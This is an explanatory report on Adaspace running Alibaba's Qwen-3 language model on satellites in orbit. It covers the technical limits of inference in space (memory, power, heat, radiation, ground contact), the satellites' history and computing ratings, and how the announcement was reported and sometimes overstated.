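# Alibaba's Qwen-3 language model in orbit on Adaspace satellites

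## What it takes to run a language model on a satellite

In November 2025 Adaspace, a satellite company in the Chinese city of Chengdu, uploaded Alibaba's language model Qwen-3 to satellites already in orbit. Operators on the ground sent the model questions and received answers within two minutes, according to Xinhua's *China's tech firm deploys AI model in orbit* (2026). Adaspace did not disclose the run until 26 January 2026, when its executive vice president, Wang Yabo, presented it as a world first. The November date comes from ARY News' *Alibaba’s Qwen-3 becomes first AI model to operate in orbit* (2026).

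Adaspace, which Lu Chuan founded in 2018, builds satellites with AI computers on board. English-language reports also call it ADA Space or Guoxing Aerospace. On 14 May 2025, a single rocket carried twelve of its computing satellites into orbit. Adaspace developed them with Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, according to China in Space's *ADA Space Eyes Launching 2,800 AI Satellites*. Qwen-3 ran on this group, the first in the Star-Compute Project, Adaspace's planned network of 2,800 computing satellites.

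Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, released Qwen-3 in April 2025 in several sizes, all open source, as Ding reported in *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race* (2025). By August 2026 the wider Qwen family had more than 460 open models and over 3 billion downloads in six months, according to company figures in Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). Anyone can download an open Qwen model, compress it and run it without connecting to Alibaba's servers. A satellite spends most of the day out of contact with the ground, so it could hardly use a model that needs such a connection.

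### From question to answer

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters little by little until the model predicts text well. The November 2025 run was inference, which means using the finished model to get an answer without changing its parameters.

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference has two stages, prefill and decode, as Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues (2026) describe in *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*. During prefill, the computer processes all the question's tokens together and stores intermediate results for each one in a working memory called the key-value cache. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the question and on everything written so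 far. Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that many recent models also generate a long run of "thought" tokens before the first visible word, which lengthens the wait.

Prefill speed depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic, because it can work on many tokens in parallel. During decode, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token, and it uses each parameter only once per read. Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that the arithmetic units spend most of this time idle.

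Memory therefore matters twice, for its size and for its speed. The size a model needs follows from a simple product:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes of memory, and one with 70 billion takes 140. The key-value cache needs additional memory. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, Patel and Singh put the cache at about half a gigabyte for a text of about 4,000 tokens and at 17 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, which is more than the model itself takes.

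Speed has a ceiling that is just as easy to work out. If the chip must read every parameter for every token, then for a single user

tokens per second ≤ memory speed in bytes per second ÷ size of the parameters in bytes

The H100, a data-center chip from the American maker NVIDIA, reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so with the 16-gigabyte model it can write at most about 210 tokens per second. Its arithmetic units could handle some 62,000 tokens per second. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or 16 billion in total, and the chip can perform about 990 trillion per second at this precision. A data center closes part of this gap by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. A satellite that answers a single question cannot do this.

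Quantization, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits, eases both constraints. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the model from 16 gigabytes to 4 and raises its maximum speed fourfold. Ma and Patterson list an ordinary low-power memory module that holds 16 gigabytes, transfers 51 gigabytes per second and uses 3 watts. With that module, the compressed model could write up to about 13 tokens per second. Established methods reach three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. However, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Satellite Intelligence*, a survey of AI on satellites, that overly aggressive quantization damages a model's reasoning and its safety training. They add that engineers must also leave memory for the cache and the satellite's other software.

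### Counting operations per second

Satellite companies usually advertise computing power rather than memory. One TOPS is a trillion operations per second, and one POPS is a quadrillion. One PFLOPS is a quadrillion operations per second on floating-point numbers, which have a fractional part and a movable decimal point. None of these units specifies the precision, which is the number of bits in each number, and a chip processes numbers with fewer bits much faster. NVIDIA's ratings for the H100 vary widely with precision.

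| Number format | Maker's rating, trillion operations per second | Without assumed sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 34 | 34 |
| 32-bit floating point | 67 | 67 |
| 16-bit floating point | 1,979 | about 990 |
| 8-bit integer | 3,958 | 1,979 |

The last column removes a second source of confusion. The higher ratings assume sparsity, meaning that two of every four parameters are zero and the chip skips them. For ordinary models the figures are half as large, as the University of Tübingen tells users of its H100 chips. The same chip can therefore be correctly rated at 0.03, 1 or 4 quadrillion operations per second, depending on the assumptions behind the rating.

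Adaspace gives the combined capacity of the twelve satellites in its first group as up to five POPS (quadrillion operations per second). EHangzhou's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026) gives it as 5 quadrillion floating-point operations per second, or five PFLOPS, which is a different claim because figures in POPS commonly count 8-bit integer operations. If Adaspace's figure does too, all twelve satellites together match between one and three H100 chips, depending on whether the count assumes sparsity. The total at 16-bit floating point would be lower still.

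Even a rating that specifies its precision gives a peak speed, which a chip may not reach in practice. Patel and Singh cite an independent test in which an AMD chip reached about 620 trillion operations per second, compared with the 1,307 trillion advertised. Decode takes much of the time when a chatbot answers, so a figure for memory speed would be more informative than a POPS rating.

### Orbits and contact with the ground

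The twelve satellites fly about 500 kilometers up, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). This is low Earth orbit, where a satellite moves at about 7.5 kilometers per second and circles the planet in roughly 95 minutes. It communicates through ground stations, whose antennas track it across the sky. The uplink carries commands, questions and files to the satellite, and the downlink carries results back.

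A ground station can communicate with the satellite only during a pass, the few minutes when the satellite is above its horizon. Lin and colleagues say a typical Earth-observation satellite makes four to six passes a day, each lasting up to about ten minutes. Contact with one station therefore totals an hour a day at best. Radio links on small satellites usually run at 30 to 100 megabits per second, so a full ten-minute pass could transfer about 2 to 7.5 gigabytes. In practice, poor signal and the low angles at the start and end of a pass reduce that amount.

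A signal takes only 1.7 to 6.7 milliseconds to travel 500 to 2,000 kilometers one way, while missing a pass can delay an exchange by hours. An exchange that begins and ends within one pass avoids that wait. An operator who wants service at any time needs either many ground stations or a way to relay data through other satellites.

Laser links offer such a relay. A satellite sends data by laser to a neighbor, which passes it on until it reaches a satellite above a ground station. These links can carry far more data than radio. Clouds can block a laser aimed at the ground, but they don't affect links between satellites. Troch and colleagues take 800 gigabits per second, from an early demonstrator by Google, as an upper bound and caution that this rate may be unrealistic over long distances.

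Lasers could also let several satellites share a model too big for one of them, but distance then becomes a serious obstacle. Troch and colleagues calculated its effect on Qwen3-235B, a large Qwen-3 model that runs in 94 successive steps, called layers. In one common way of dividing the model, data must travel to a second satellite and back at every layer. With satellites 100 kilometers apart, each round trip takes two thirds of a millisecond, and 94 of them take 63 milliseconds. That delay alone limits the model to about 16 tokens per second for each user, however much data the link can carry. To share a model this way, the satellites would have to fly within about a kilometer of each other. If one satellite instead reads the question and a second writes the answer, they need only one large transfer per question and can be a thousand kilometers apart.

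### Power, heat and particles

Solar panels supply all of a satellite's electricity. In most low orbits, the satellite passes through the Earth's shadow and runs on batteries while it is there. In an example from Troch and colleagues, this lasts up to 36 minutes of a 97-minute orbit. If the computer is to run without a break, the batteries and the extra panels to charge them can make up about a third of the launched mass of the satellite's components. A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this extra mass because it follows the line between day and night, which keeps the satellite in sunlight almost all the time.

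Small satellites have little power to spare in any orbit. Lin and colleagues estimate that a satellite weighing some tens of kilograms has 10 to 50 watts available for its computer, while a single H100 GPU draws up to 700 watts. Such a satellite typically has only 10 to 100 watt-hours available for AI, and a 50-watt computer uses 30 watt-hours during a 36-minute eclipse. Repeated charging also wears down the batteries, which can lose up to a quarter of their capacity in about six months. Larger satellites have more power, and Adaspace designed a flat satellite body with folding solar wings to increase the supply to its computers.

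Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. On Earth, air or water carries it away, but a satellite in a vacuum has to shed it as infrared radiation from its outer surfaces, which is slow unless those surfaces are large. In *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran small models that read images as well as text, including Alibaba's 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, on two satellites in low orbit. On one of them, the computer's housing warmed from 45°C to 55°C in 48 seconds, and the satellite cut power to the computer.

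Besides causing a delay, such a cutoff erases the half-finished answer and the key-value cache from working memory, because the satellite's control system, which manages power and safety, switches off the computer regardless of what it is doing. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by saving progress to permanent storage at chosen points, so that the model could resume after a restart. Their software kept the work going through repeated shutdowns during a 72-hour trial in orbit. Adaspace uses modules that absorb heat as the material inside them changes phase. These can extend a burst of computing, but they must eventually release the heat.

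Another hazard is fast particles from the sun and deep space, which can strike a chip and flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. The harm depends on which bit flips. In a 16-bit floating-point parameter with the value 0.5, a flip in the last place changes it to about 0.5005, which nobody would notice. A flip in the leading bit of the exponent changes it to 32,768. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) reports ground-based simulations of flips in model parameters. It describes how the abnormal values spread from layer to layer and can cause incoherent text, drifting meaning or a sudden breakdown. How often this happens to a model in orbit depends on the hardware and its protection.

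Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* that modern chips are more vulnerable to radiation-induced errors because their transistors are smaller and work at lower voltages. Restarting the computer clears many errors but interrupts its work. In the worst stretches of the satellite records that Huang and colleagues examined, reboots occurred once a minute. Over the years, radiation also permanently damages electronics.

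Radiation-hardened processors are slow. Lin and colleagues put them below a billion floating-point operations per second, against a few trillion for commercial graphics chips on satellites. A language model of any size practically needs commercial chips, with spare parts, error-correcting memory and software checks to compensate for their vulnerability to radiation. Engineers can also combine the two types, as in NASA's Mars rover Perseverance, which has a hardened main computer and a commercial phone processor. *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (2026) cites this arrangement and a satellite that carries an H100.

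Nobody can visit a satellite to replace a failed part or add memory, so its memory is fixed for its whole life, which Adaspace designs to be three to five years. Satellites with graphics chips typically have 8 to 32 gigabytes. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, so it would not fit on a single one of these satellites.

### Loading a model before or after launch

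Engineers can install a model on a satellite before launch or upload it once the satellite is in orbit. Before launch, they can copy the model over a cable and test it on the actual computer for as long as they need. A model sent later has to travel over the uplink, possibly in pieces over several passes, and arrive without errors. It must also fit the memory and run on the chips already on board. The University of Würzburg has done this on a small scale with its satellite InnoCube. According to the university's *One year in space* (2026), the team trains an AI controller on the ground to manage the satellite's orientation, then uploads it for testing in orbit.

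Uploading a model after launch is attractive because language models become outdated much faster than satellites. Alibaba released Qwen-3 about two weeks before Adaspace's twelve satellites lifted off, and Adaspace must have settled their hardware by then. Wang's claim to a first is about sending a general-purpose model from the ground to satellites already operating in orbit, so an earlier model that was on board at liftoff would not contradict it.

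## September 2024 to May 2025: Adaspace's first language-model tests and the twelve satellites

Adaspace had run an AI model in orbit a year before Qwen-3. On 24 September 2024, a Smart Dragon-3 rocket took off from the sea near Haiyang in eastern China with eight satellites. The next day Adaspace began testing a large AI model on one of them, and by 5 October it had completed 13 tests. The model had to answer several types of question under various operating and temperature conditions, according to Xinhua's *China's in-orbit satellite performs AI large-model tests* (2024).

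Adaspace concluded that the model could run in space, that the satellite was reliable and that its payload, the AI computer it carried, delivered the expected computing power. Varying the temperature made the tests more useful because a computer in a vacuum can overheat within a minute. Xinhua relied on the company's announcement and gives no sample questions, answers, response times or error counts. Its report is evidence of little more than that a model ran repeatedly over eleven days.

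Adaspace's *Application Proof*, its first application to list shares in Hong Kong, identifies the satellite as XSD-15. Adaspace developed it with the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), and CUHK's *Annual Report 2023–2024* calls it the "Hong Kong Youth Scientific Innovation" satellite. Wang Yabo of Adaspace described it as a source of three-dimensional maps for low-flying aircraft, according to *一箭八星，两颗有浙江血统*, a report from the launch site by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024). Answering questions was a secondary job. Adaspace's next step was to have it generate 3D images in orbit.

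Neither Xinhua nor Adaspace names the model. Xinhua calls it Adaspace's own "AI large model". Adaspace called it a "large-scale AI model" in January 2025, but the company history in its listing document, *歷史、發展及公司架構* (2026), describes the same test as the world's first run of a general-purpose large model on a satellite.

The questions suggest a language model, and *SpaceMoE* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an overview of ways to divide models among satellites, classifies it as one. But the Chinese term for a large model also covers models that work with images. And CUHK (2026) presents its newer satellite, CUHK Sat-1, as the first in the world with a large language model on board, which would be odd if XSD-15 had carried one. That claim is weak evidence, though, because Qwen-3 was already answering questions in orbit in November 2025. Without the 2024 model's name or size, an outsider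 cannot tell how far the test undercuts Adaspace's later claim to a first.

### Seven generations of onboard computers

Adaspace began by building AI payloads and launched its first satellite with AI on board in December 2018. That satellite and its immediate successors processed only their own data, mostly images of the ground. Since 2023 the company has also built what it calls AI computing satellites, which can work for other spacecraft and for users on the ground. The listing document that Adaspace filed in May 2026 describes seven generations of payload.

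| Generation | Computing power | Increase over the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| First | more than 5 TOPS | |
| Second | more than 7 TOPS | about 1.4 times |
| Third | more than 21 TOPS | about 3 times |
| Fourth | 248 TOPS | about 12 times |
| Fifth | 744 TOPS | 3 times |
| Sixth | 2 POPS | 2.7 times |
| Seventh | at least 10 POPS | at least 5 times |

Adaspace expected to install the seventh generation in satellites launching in 2026. One of these computers would have twice the rated computing power of the entire first group of twelve satellites. The company aims for about 100 POPS in a later, undated generation. The fifth generation has exactly three times the computing power of the fourth, so it may combine three of the earlier modules, but Adaspace does not confirm this. The company does not state the number format used for the ratings.

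Each computer has two kinds of chip. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading a new configuration, controls the payload, reports on its condition and prepares incoming data. A graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs thousands of calculations at once, provides most of the computing power for running AI models. This design suits a satellite with little electricity because the FPGA can handle routine work without the GPU. A power management system distributes electricity according to the workload.

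Adaspace uses off-the-shelf computing modules to keep costs down, and adds backups in case one fails. It hardens the core chips against radiation and uses error-correcting codes, which store a few extra bits with the data so that the computer can find and repair a bit that a particle has flipped.

The software divides the computer's resources among several programs, much as a cloud provider divides a server among customers. Adaspace packages each of its AI algorithms in a container, which holds the program and everything it needs to run. This lets operators replace an algorithm remotely without rebuilding the rest of the system, an ability that uploads like Qwen-3's depend on.

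The heat-storage modules work like a block of wax that absorbs the computer's heat as it melts, while its temperature hardly rises. Adaspace does not name its material, but a kilogram of ordinary paraffin absorbs roughly 200 kilojoules as it melts, which is the heat a 100-watt computer produces in about 33 minutes. The wax must then solidify before the next long session, so such a module suits a few questions at a time better than continuous service. Adaspace also connects the computer's cooling to the body of the satellite, whose flat shape helps it shed heat.

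This account comes from a company seeking investors. Adaspace doesn't name the chip maker or give figures for memory size, memory speed or power consumption, the details that matter most for a language model.

### The launch of May 2025

The twelve satellites launched on a Long March 2D rocket from the Jiuquan launch center in northwestern China at 12:12 on 14 May 2025. They share a single orbital plane, so they follow one another around the same ring. China in Space describes two satellite designs. One is flat and stackable so that many can fit on a rocket, and the other has a more conventional shape and can fill spare room on other missions.

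He and Sheng (2025), who visited Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou a month after the launch, report that the group has 30 terabytes of combined storage and laser links between satellites that run at 100 gigabits per second, ten times the rate of the previous equipment. At that speed, one satellite could send another an 8-billion-parameter model, stored at 16 bits per parameter, in about 1.3 seconds. Aiming the lasers is difficult because each has to hit a terminal the width of a teacup on another satellite up to 1,500 kilometers away, while both satellites move at orbital speed.

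Some links may not reach the full rate. The engineers dropped an earlier plan to make the links as fast as possible and instead sought a balance of reliability, cost and schedule. They decided to test laser links at several speeds and with several transmission methods to learn which would suit a larger network.

Connecting the satellites to the ground took similar effort. The engineers wanted satellites and ground stations to exchange data by internet-style protocols instead of over a dedicated connection for each satellite. Before launch, they tested 30 ways of connecting the twelve satellites and two ground stations. The system had more than 100 pieces of hardware, over 200 programs and nearly a million lines of code. One mistake short-circuited an AI computer and a router, and the staff had to rewire them by hand.

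Two of the satellites also carry detectors that measure the polarization of cosmic X-rays, the direction in which the waves vibrate. According to Science and Technology Daily's *'Three-Body Computing Constellation' Conquers Limits* (2025), these satellites are to detect and classify short-lived events such as gamma-ray bursts and coordinate their observations. A burst may end long before a satellite next contacts the ground, so this work requires an onboard computer.

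A month after launch, the engineers were still testing satellites one at a time, during contacts of less than ten minutes. In February 2026, after almost nine months of tests, the Hangzhou government's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026) reported that the satellites had formed a network. Chen and colleagues write that the May 2025 launch extended Adaspace's work from one satellite to "multi-satellite collaborative inference". That describes what the satellites were designed to do, but neither He and Sheng nor the Hangzhou government reports several satellites running one model together.

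### Why the total is five POPS

The published figures for computing power do not seem to add up. China in Space gives a capacity of up to 744 TOPS for each satellite. Twelve computers of that size would provide

12 × 744 = 8,928 TOPS, or about 8.9 POPS.

Yet Adaspace's listing document puts the whole group at "up to five POPS". Zhejiang Lab uses the same total.

He and Sheng offer a way out: they give 744 TOPS as the highest figure for any single satellite. The others must then have weaker computers, and Adaspace's fourth generation, with 248 TOPS, is an obvious candidate. If *n* satellites have the stronger computer and the rest have the weaker one, the total is

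744*n* + 248 × (12 − *n*) TOPS.

With four of the stronger computers (*n* = 4), the total is 4,960 TOPS, which rounds to five POPS. Three would give about 4.5 POPS and five about 5.5, so only four fits the published total. Neither Adaspace nor Zhejiang Lab has confirmed this split. Some satellites could instead carry a different computer, perhaps one from Zhejiang Lab, and that mixture might produce the same total.

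For a language model, the computing capacity of a single satellite matters more than the group's total. If Qwen-3 ran on one satellite, it had at most 744 TOPS, about a seventh of that total, and on one of the weaker satellites it would have had only a twentieth.

### Two projects, one group of satellites

Adaspace calls the twelve satellites group 01 of its Star-Compute Project, and Zhejiang Lab calls them the first satellites of its own Three-Body Computing Constellation. The two projects have different leaders and different plans, although China in Space treats them as one project with a common target of 2,800 satellites.

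In July 2024, before either network existed, Adaspace signed a framework agreement on space computing with a research institution in Zhejiang province. The listing document does not name the institution, but the description fits Zhejiang Lab. Adaspace's XSD-21, which carried a computer from Zhejiang Lab, launched in September on the same rocket as XSD-15. Wang and colleagues reported that the computer weighed less than a kilogram and provided 32 TOPS. It could compress images to a tenth of their size and detect faults in its own software. Its predecessor, in orbit since February 2024, had completed more than a hundred tests by September.

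Adaspace started the Star-Compute Project in November 2024 with companies, universities and research institutes. Wang Jian, the director of Zhejiang Lab, presented plans for the Three-Body constellation at that year's World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The name refers to Newton's three-body problem, the complicated motion of three bodies that attract one another. Wang uses it as a metaphor for organizations with different strengths working together.

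The projects also differ in purpose. Zhejiang Lab mainly wants to process the data satellites collect, because less than a tenth of it reaches the ground in usable form. Adaspace wants to sell computing to machines such as self-driving vehicles, drones and robots, and to train AI models in orbit, according to *全球首次!通用大模型太空在轨部署成功* (Guan, 2026). An image-analysis model would be enough for much of Zhejiang Lab's program, but a general-purpose model such as Qwen-3 fits Adaspace's plan better.

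Zhejiang Lab's targets have changed several times. When the first twelve satellites were launched, Wang Jian spoke of thousands of satellites with a total of 1,000 POPS, according to China Daily's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025). Ten days later, Science and Technology Daily reported a goal of more than 50 satellites by the end of 2025 and about 100 by 2027. He and Sheng give a target of 1,000 satellites before 2035. By July 2026, the target date for a network of roughly that size was 2032, according to Li Jiaying's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026) in China Daily. The computing power in orbit was still that of the first twelve satellites. A thousand satellites with a total of 1,000 POPS would average one POPS each, more than twice the first group's average.

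The two organizations tend not to name each other. He and Sheng mention partner teams and quote the founder of a laser company, but they do not name Adaspace. Adaspace refers to its partner only as a research institution in Zhejiang. This helps explain why news reports credit the same satellites to one or the other.

In 2025, a state-owned company in Sichuan, which the listing document calls "Customer L" or "Company L", acquired ten AI computing satellites from Adaspace through a finance lease. Leasing companies paid Adaspace for the satellites and own them until the customer has made all its lease payments. These ten are almost certainly XSD-27 to XSD-36, which the document lists together. The Zhejiang institution ordered the other two, which would be XSD-37 and XSD-38.

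Zhejiang Lab also ordered payload services for ten AI computing satellites. If these are the ten that went to the Sichuan company, the lab is involved in all twelve satellites, even though it bought only two. That would reconcile its description of the group with Adaspace's sales records.

By the time of the Qwen-3 run, Adaspace had apparently sold every satellite in the group. Under its usual service agreement, it operates a customer's satellite without charge and shares the rights to the data. The listing document describes these data rights but not who may decide which AI models run on the computers. Adaspace and its customers must have had some arrangement for this, since the company presents the Qwen-3 run as its own achievement.

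### Models on board before Qwen-3

The twelve satellites launched with an 8-billion-parameter model. Science and Technology Daily calls it the constellation's "intelligent brain". Its task is to assign work to the satellites, combine data from different sensors and complete observations of the Earth without waiting for instructions. Zhejiang Lab hopes to cut the time between taking a picture of a forest fire and recognizing the fire from hours to minutes or even seconds. Li Jiaying describes the model as the largest in orbit for remote sensing, which means observing the Earth from a distance.

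In a demonstration, Li Chao, a chief engineer at Zhejiang Lab, asked this model in ordinary language whether there was any water near the laboratory. Within seconds the model returned data and images of nearby lakes and rivers. In their account, He and Sheng do not specify whether the copy that answered was on a satellite or on the ground. To answer within seconds from orbit, a satellite would have had to be in contact with the ground at that moment, directly or through a relay.

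In September 2025, Adaspace deployed a model that analyzes traffic in remote-sensing data, according to Chen and colleagues. They mention it in a single sentence, without giving its name, size or results. They also don't identify the satellite, which was probably in the first group. Such a model could in principle count vehicles on board and send down a short table instead of large images.

Other models may have run in the same months. The Hangzhou government counted ten models on the constellation in February 2026, and Li Jiaying reported twenty in July. Neither dated the individual models, so it is unclear how many came before Qwen-3 or whether the counts include it. The two models from 2025 whose purpose is known were both for interpreting Earth observations. Qwen-3 had no such specialty and was uploaded to the satellites six months after launch.

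## November 2025 to January 2026: the Qwen-3 run and its announcement

Adaspace's operators uploaded Qwen-3 to the first group of satellites in November 2025. They then sent up a question, the model computed an answer in orbit, and the satellite transmitted the result to the ground. The operators repeated this several times. Guan reported in Science and Technology Daily that the whole process took under two minutes.

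Those two minutes start when a question is sent from the ground, so they exclude the earlier upload of the model itself, a much larger transfer whose duration Adaspace has not given. Guan's sentence could refer to one question or several, because the Chinese word for "question" has the same form in the singular and the plural. Zheng (2026), in *Chinese aerospace firm unveils massive space computing plan*, uses the plural "prompts", and Xinhua's wording could mean that all the experiments together took two minutes. But Guan calls the tasks end-to-end, which suggests that each had its own upload and return, so two minutes per task is the most natural reading.

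Translation also causes difficulty because the Chinese term *tuili* (推理) can mean either running a trained model or reasoning. Guan writes of *tuili* tasks, which Xinhua's English report translates as "reasoning tasks". Zheng uses "inference" in one paragraph and "reasoning" in the next. Adaspace probably meant only that the model ran and produced answers.

Abdul Rahim (2026), in *AI in Space*, describes Qwen-3 as having a thinking mode for complex problems and a faster mode for ordinary questions. Adaspace has not disclosed which mode it used in orbit.

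### The announcement in Beijing

Wang Yabo, who oversees Adaspace's satellite business, announced the run on 26 January 2026 at a seminar on space computing in Beijing. He joined the company in 2022, and his responsibilities include its applications for radio frequencies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, organized the seminar. Its title began with 星算 ("star compute"), which is also the Chinese name of Adaspace's Star-Compute Project.

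Wang's claim was narrower than many headlines suggest. He said Adaspace was the first to send a general-purpose large model from the ground to satellites already operating in orbit and deploy it there. In Xinhua's translation, the model went "from ground control to an operational satellite constellation in orbit". "Ground control" could suggest that the model took over some control of the satellites, but the Chinese phrase in Guan's report means "from the ground".

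According to Guan, an unnamed expert at the seminar said the practical benefit is that an operator can replace a model as needs change. The expert compared the run with that of Starcloud, an American company backed by Nvidia, which had announced in November 2025 that it was running an open model in orbit. The expert said the ability to upload models put China a big step ahead. Zheng presents updating as something the run had already made possible.

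After uploading Qwen-3, Adaspace would still have to put a second model, or a new version of Qwen-3, on the same satellite to show that it can replace models in orbit. In its May 2026 listing document, the company reports that in January 2026 it deployed UI-TARS, a model from TikTok's owner ByteDance, and had it complete tasks with images in space. UI-TARS reads pictures of a computer screen and works out where to click or type. If UI-TARS ran on the same satellites as Qwen-3, Adaspace switched between models from two companies in about two months. The document does not identify the satellites or specify whether the engineers removed Qwen-3 or kept both models on board.

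Adaspace could already replace its image-analysis algorithms in orbit, but each does only one job, such as discarding pictures that show only clouds. The operator uploads a general-purpose language model once and can then use it for a much wider range of tasks, sending each new one as a short text.

### How the news spread

Xinhua, Science and Technology Daily and the Chinese business news outlet Star Market Daily all based their accounts on Wang's announcement. The South China Morning Post followed on 27 January with *Alibaba’s Qwen-3 becomes world’s first AI model to operate in orbit* (2026). It took its account of the run from Star Market Daily and its description of the satellites from another Chinese newspaper, Securities Times.

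Other outlets then relied on the South China Morning Post. ForkLog's *Alibaba's Qwen-3 AI Model Launched into Space* (2026) credits it directly, while Lahiri's *Alibaba's Qwen-3 Makes History As First AI To Operate In Orbit* (2026) cites Star Market Daily through the Post. Many reports repeat the two-minute figure, but they don't independently confirm it, because it always traces back to Adaspace.

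The accounts differ on several points:

- **Date of the run.** Guan, Zheng and the South China Morning Post all give November 2025. Xinhua gives no date, so its readers could easily place the run in January.
- **Place of the seminar.** Guan names Beijing. Xinhua's report carries the dateline Guangzhou, a city in southern China, but a dateline normally shows where a news agency filed a story. Xinhua does not give a location for the seminar, so the two reports don't conflict.
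- **Number of satellites.** Xinhua has the model "aboard its orbiting satellites" and later has questions going to "the satellite". ARY News describes a deployment on the constellation of twelve, while Abdul Rahim has a single satellite hosting Qwen-3.

The last difference probably comes from Adaspace's terminology. The company calls all twelve satellites together its first space computing center, so a model on one of them is in the "center", just as a program on one server is in a data center. Guan's account is consistent with the use of only one satellite.

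The reports differ more on what Qwen-3 was first to do. Guan and Xinhua both limit the claim, as Wang did, to a model uploaded from the ground to satellites already in operation. The South China Morning Post mentions the upload in its opening sentence, but its headline omits it and calls Qwen-3 the first AI model to operate in orbit. ARY News has much the same headline. Lahiri calls Qwen-3 the first general-purpose AI to run inference in orbit.

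These broader versions conflict with Adaspace's own account of its history. In its listing document, the company describes its 2024 test as the first run of a model in orbit and the Qwen-3 run as the first deployment in orbit. Both claims can be true only if "deployment" means more than running a model, presumably uploading the model after the satellite's launch.

### Alibaba's part

Several headlines credit Alibaba with the run. Lahiri, who writes for investors, describes it as Alibaba taking its AI ambitions into space and sees it as a new source of growth for the company's cloud business. Abdul Rahim goes further and writes that Alibaba itself deployed the model, in a joint mission with Adaspace and Zhejiang Lab.

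Guan and Xinhua describe the deployment as Adaspace's work and credit Alibaba only with making the model. Adaspace didn't need Alibaba's involvement, since anyone can download Qwen-3. Adaspace names several universities and a maker of laser terminals as research partners, but not Alibaba. Alibaba's engineers may still have helped compress the model or adapt it to the satellites' chips, but neither Guan nor Xinhua mentions this.

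It is unclear whether Alibaba made its own statement. Guan, Xinhua, Zheng and ARY News cite nobody from the company. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, discloses this and attributes its account of the run to Wang.

That ownership is a reason to read the paper's headline with care, since the headline puts the owner's product first and is broader than Wang's claim. Xinhua and China Daily mention neither company in their headlines. ARY News and ForkLog have no such tie, but they also lead with Alibaba, which is much better known abroad than a satellite maker from Chengdu.

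### The mistaken date of May 2025

The satellites were launched in May 2025, and Qwen-3 was deployed on them in November. Abdul Rahim dates the deployment to May, but he writes in the same article that testing in orbit was under way from November, which supports the later date.

Ding reported that Alibaba released Qwen-3 only two weeks before the launch, so it was hardly available in time. The language model on board at liftoff was the Earth observation model. The error also undermines the achievement that Abdul Rahim's article celebrates, because if Qwen-3 had been on the rocket, Adaspace would not have uploaded it to working satellites and Wang's claim would be false.

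Abdul Rahim also credits Qwen-3 with months of tests of networking, onboard computing and system monitoring. Those appear to be the tests that the Hangzhou government reported for the whole constellation, and running Qwen-3 was at most a small part of them.

### What Adaspace has disclosed

Adaspace's listing document records the run in a single line in a list of milestones. That line describes it as the world's first in-orbit deployment and technical verification of a general-purpose large model, and names Alibaba's Qwen3 in brackets. The document's more detailed description of the company's satellites and their computers does not mention Qwen-3. Adaspace instead cites the 2024 test to show investors that its satellites can run large models.

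Together with the press reports, that line leaves the following picture.

| Subject | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 | The day, and how long the trial lasted |
| Model | Alibaba's Qwen-3 | Its size, exact version and precision |
| Upload | From the ground to satellites in orbit | File size, duration and number of passes |
| Satellites | The first group | Which of the twelve ran the model, and how many |
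| Computer | Up to 744 TOPS on one satellite | Chip, memory, power use and temperature |
| Tasks | Several, each with an answer returned | Their exact number, the questions, the answers and any failures |
| Time | Under two minutes for the whole cycle | Computing time and tokens per second |

The most important missing detail is the model's size, without which it is hard to judge how demanding the run was. Alibaba released versions of Qwen-3 with between 0.6 billion and 235 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the smallest takes 1.2 gigabytes of memory and the largest takes 470. A phone can run the smallest, while the largest would not fit in the memory of a typical satellite even after heavy compression.

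Nobody outside Adaspace can judge how well the model worked without the questions and answers. A small or heavily compressed model can write fluent sentences that are wrong. Adaspace could check for damage by giving the same questions to an identical copy on the ground, with both copies set to choose the most probable token at every step. The two should produce nearly the same text, with small differences caused by rounding on different chips. A large difference would suggest a faulty upload or bits flipped by radiation. Adaspace has not reported such a comparison.

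The company probably has much of the missing information. Under its usual procedure for customers, a satellite logs the time of each task, its own position and its payload settings. For the Qwen-3 run, the position would help identify which ground station the satellite was in contact with, and the times could help distinguish time spent computing from time spent on radio transmission. Publishing one such log, with the model's exact name, would answer many of the questions in the table.

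An outside test would be stronger evidence. Adaspace records in the same list of milestones that a trial with a robot in March 2026 passed a test by CAICT. Its entry for Qwen-3 mentions no outside tester, although CAICT hosted the seminar where Wang announced the run. Adaspace also had reasons to present its work favorably, as it was seeking a stock-market listing and completed a funding round of 3.55 billion yuan in April 2026.

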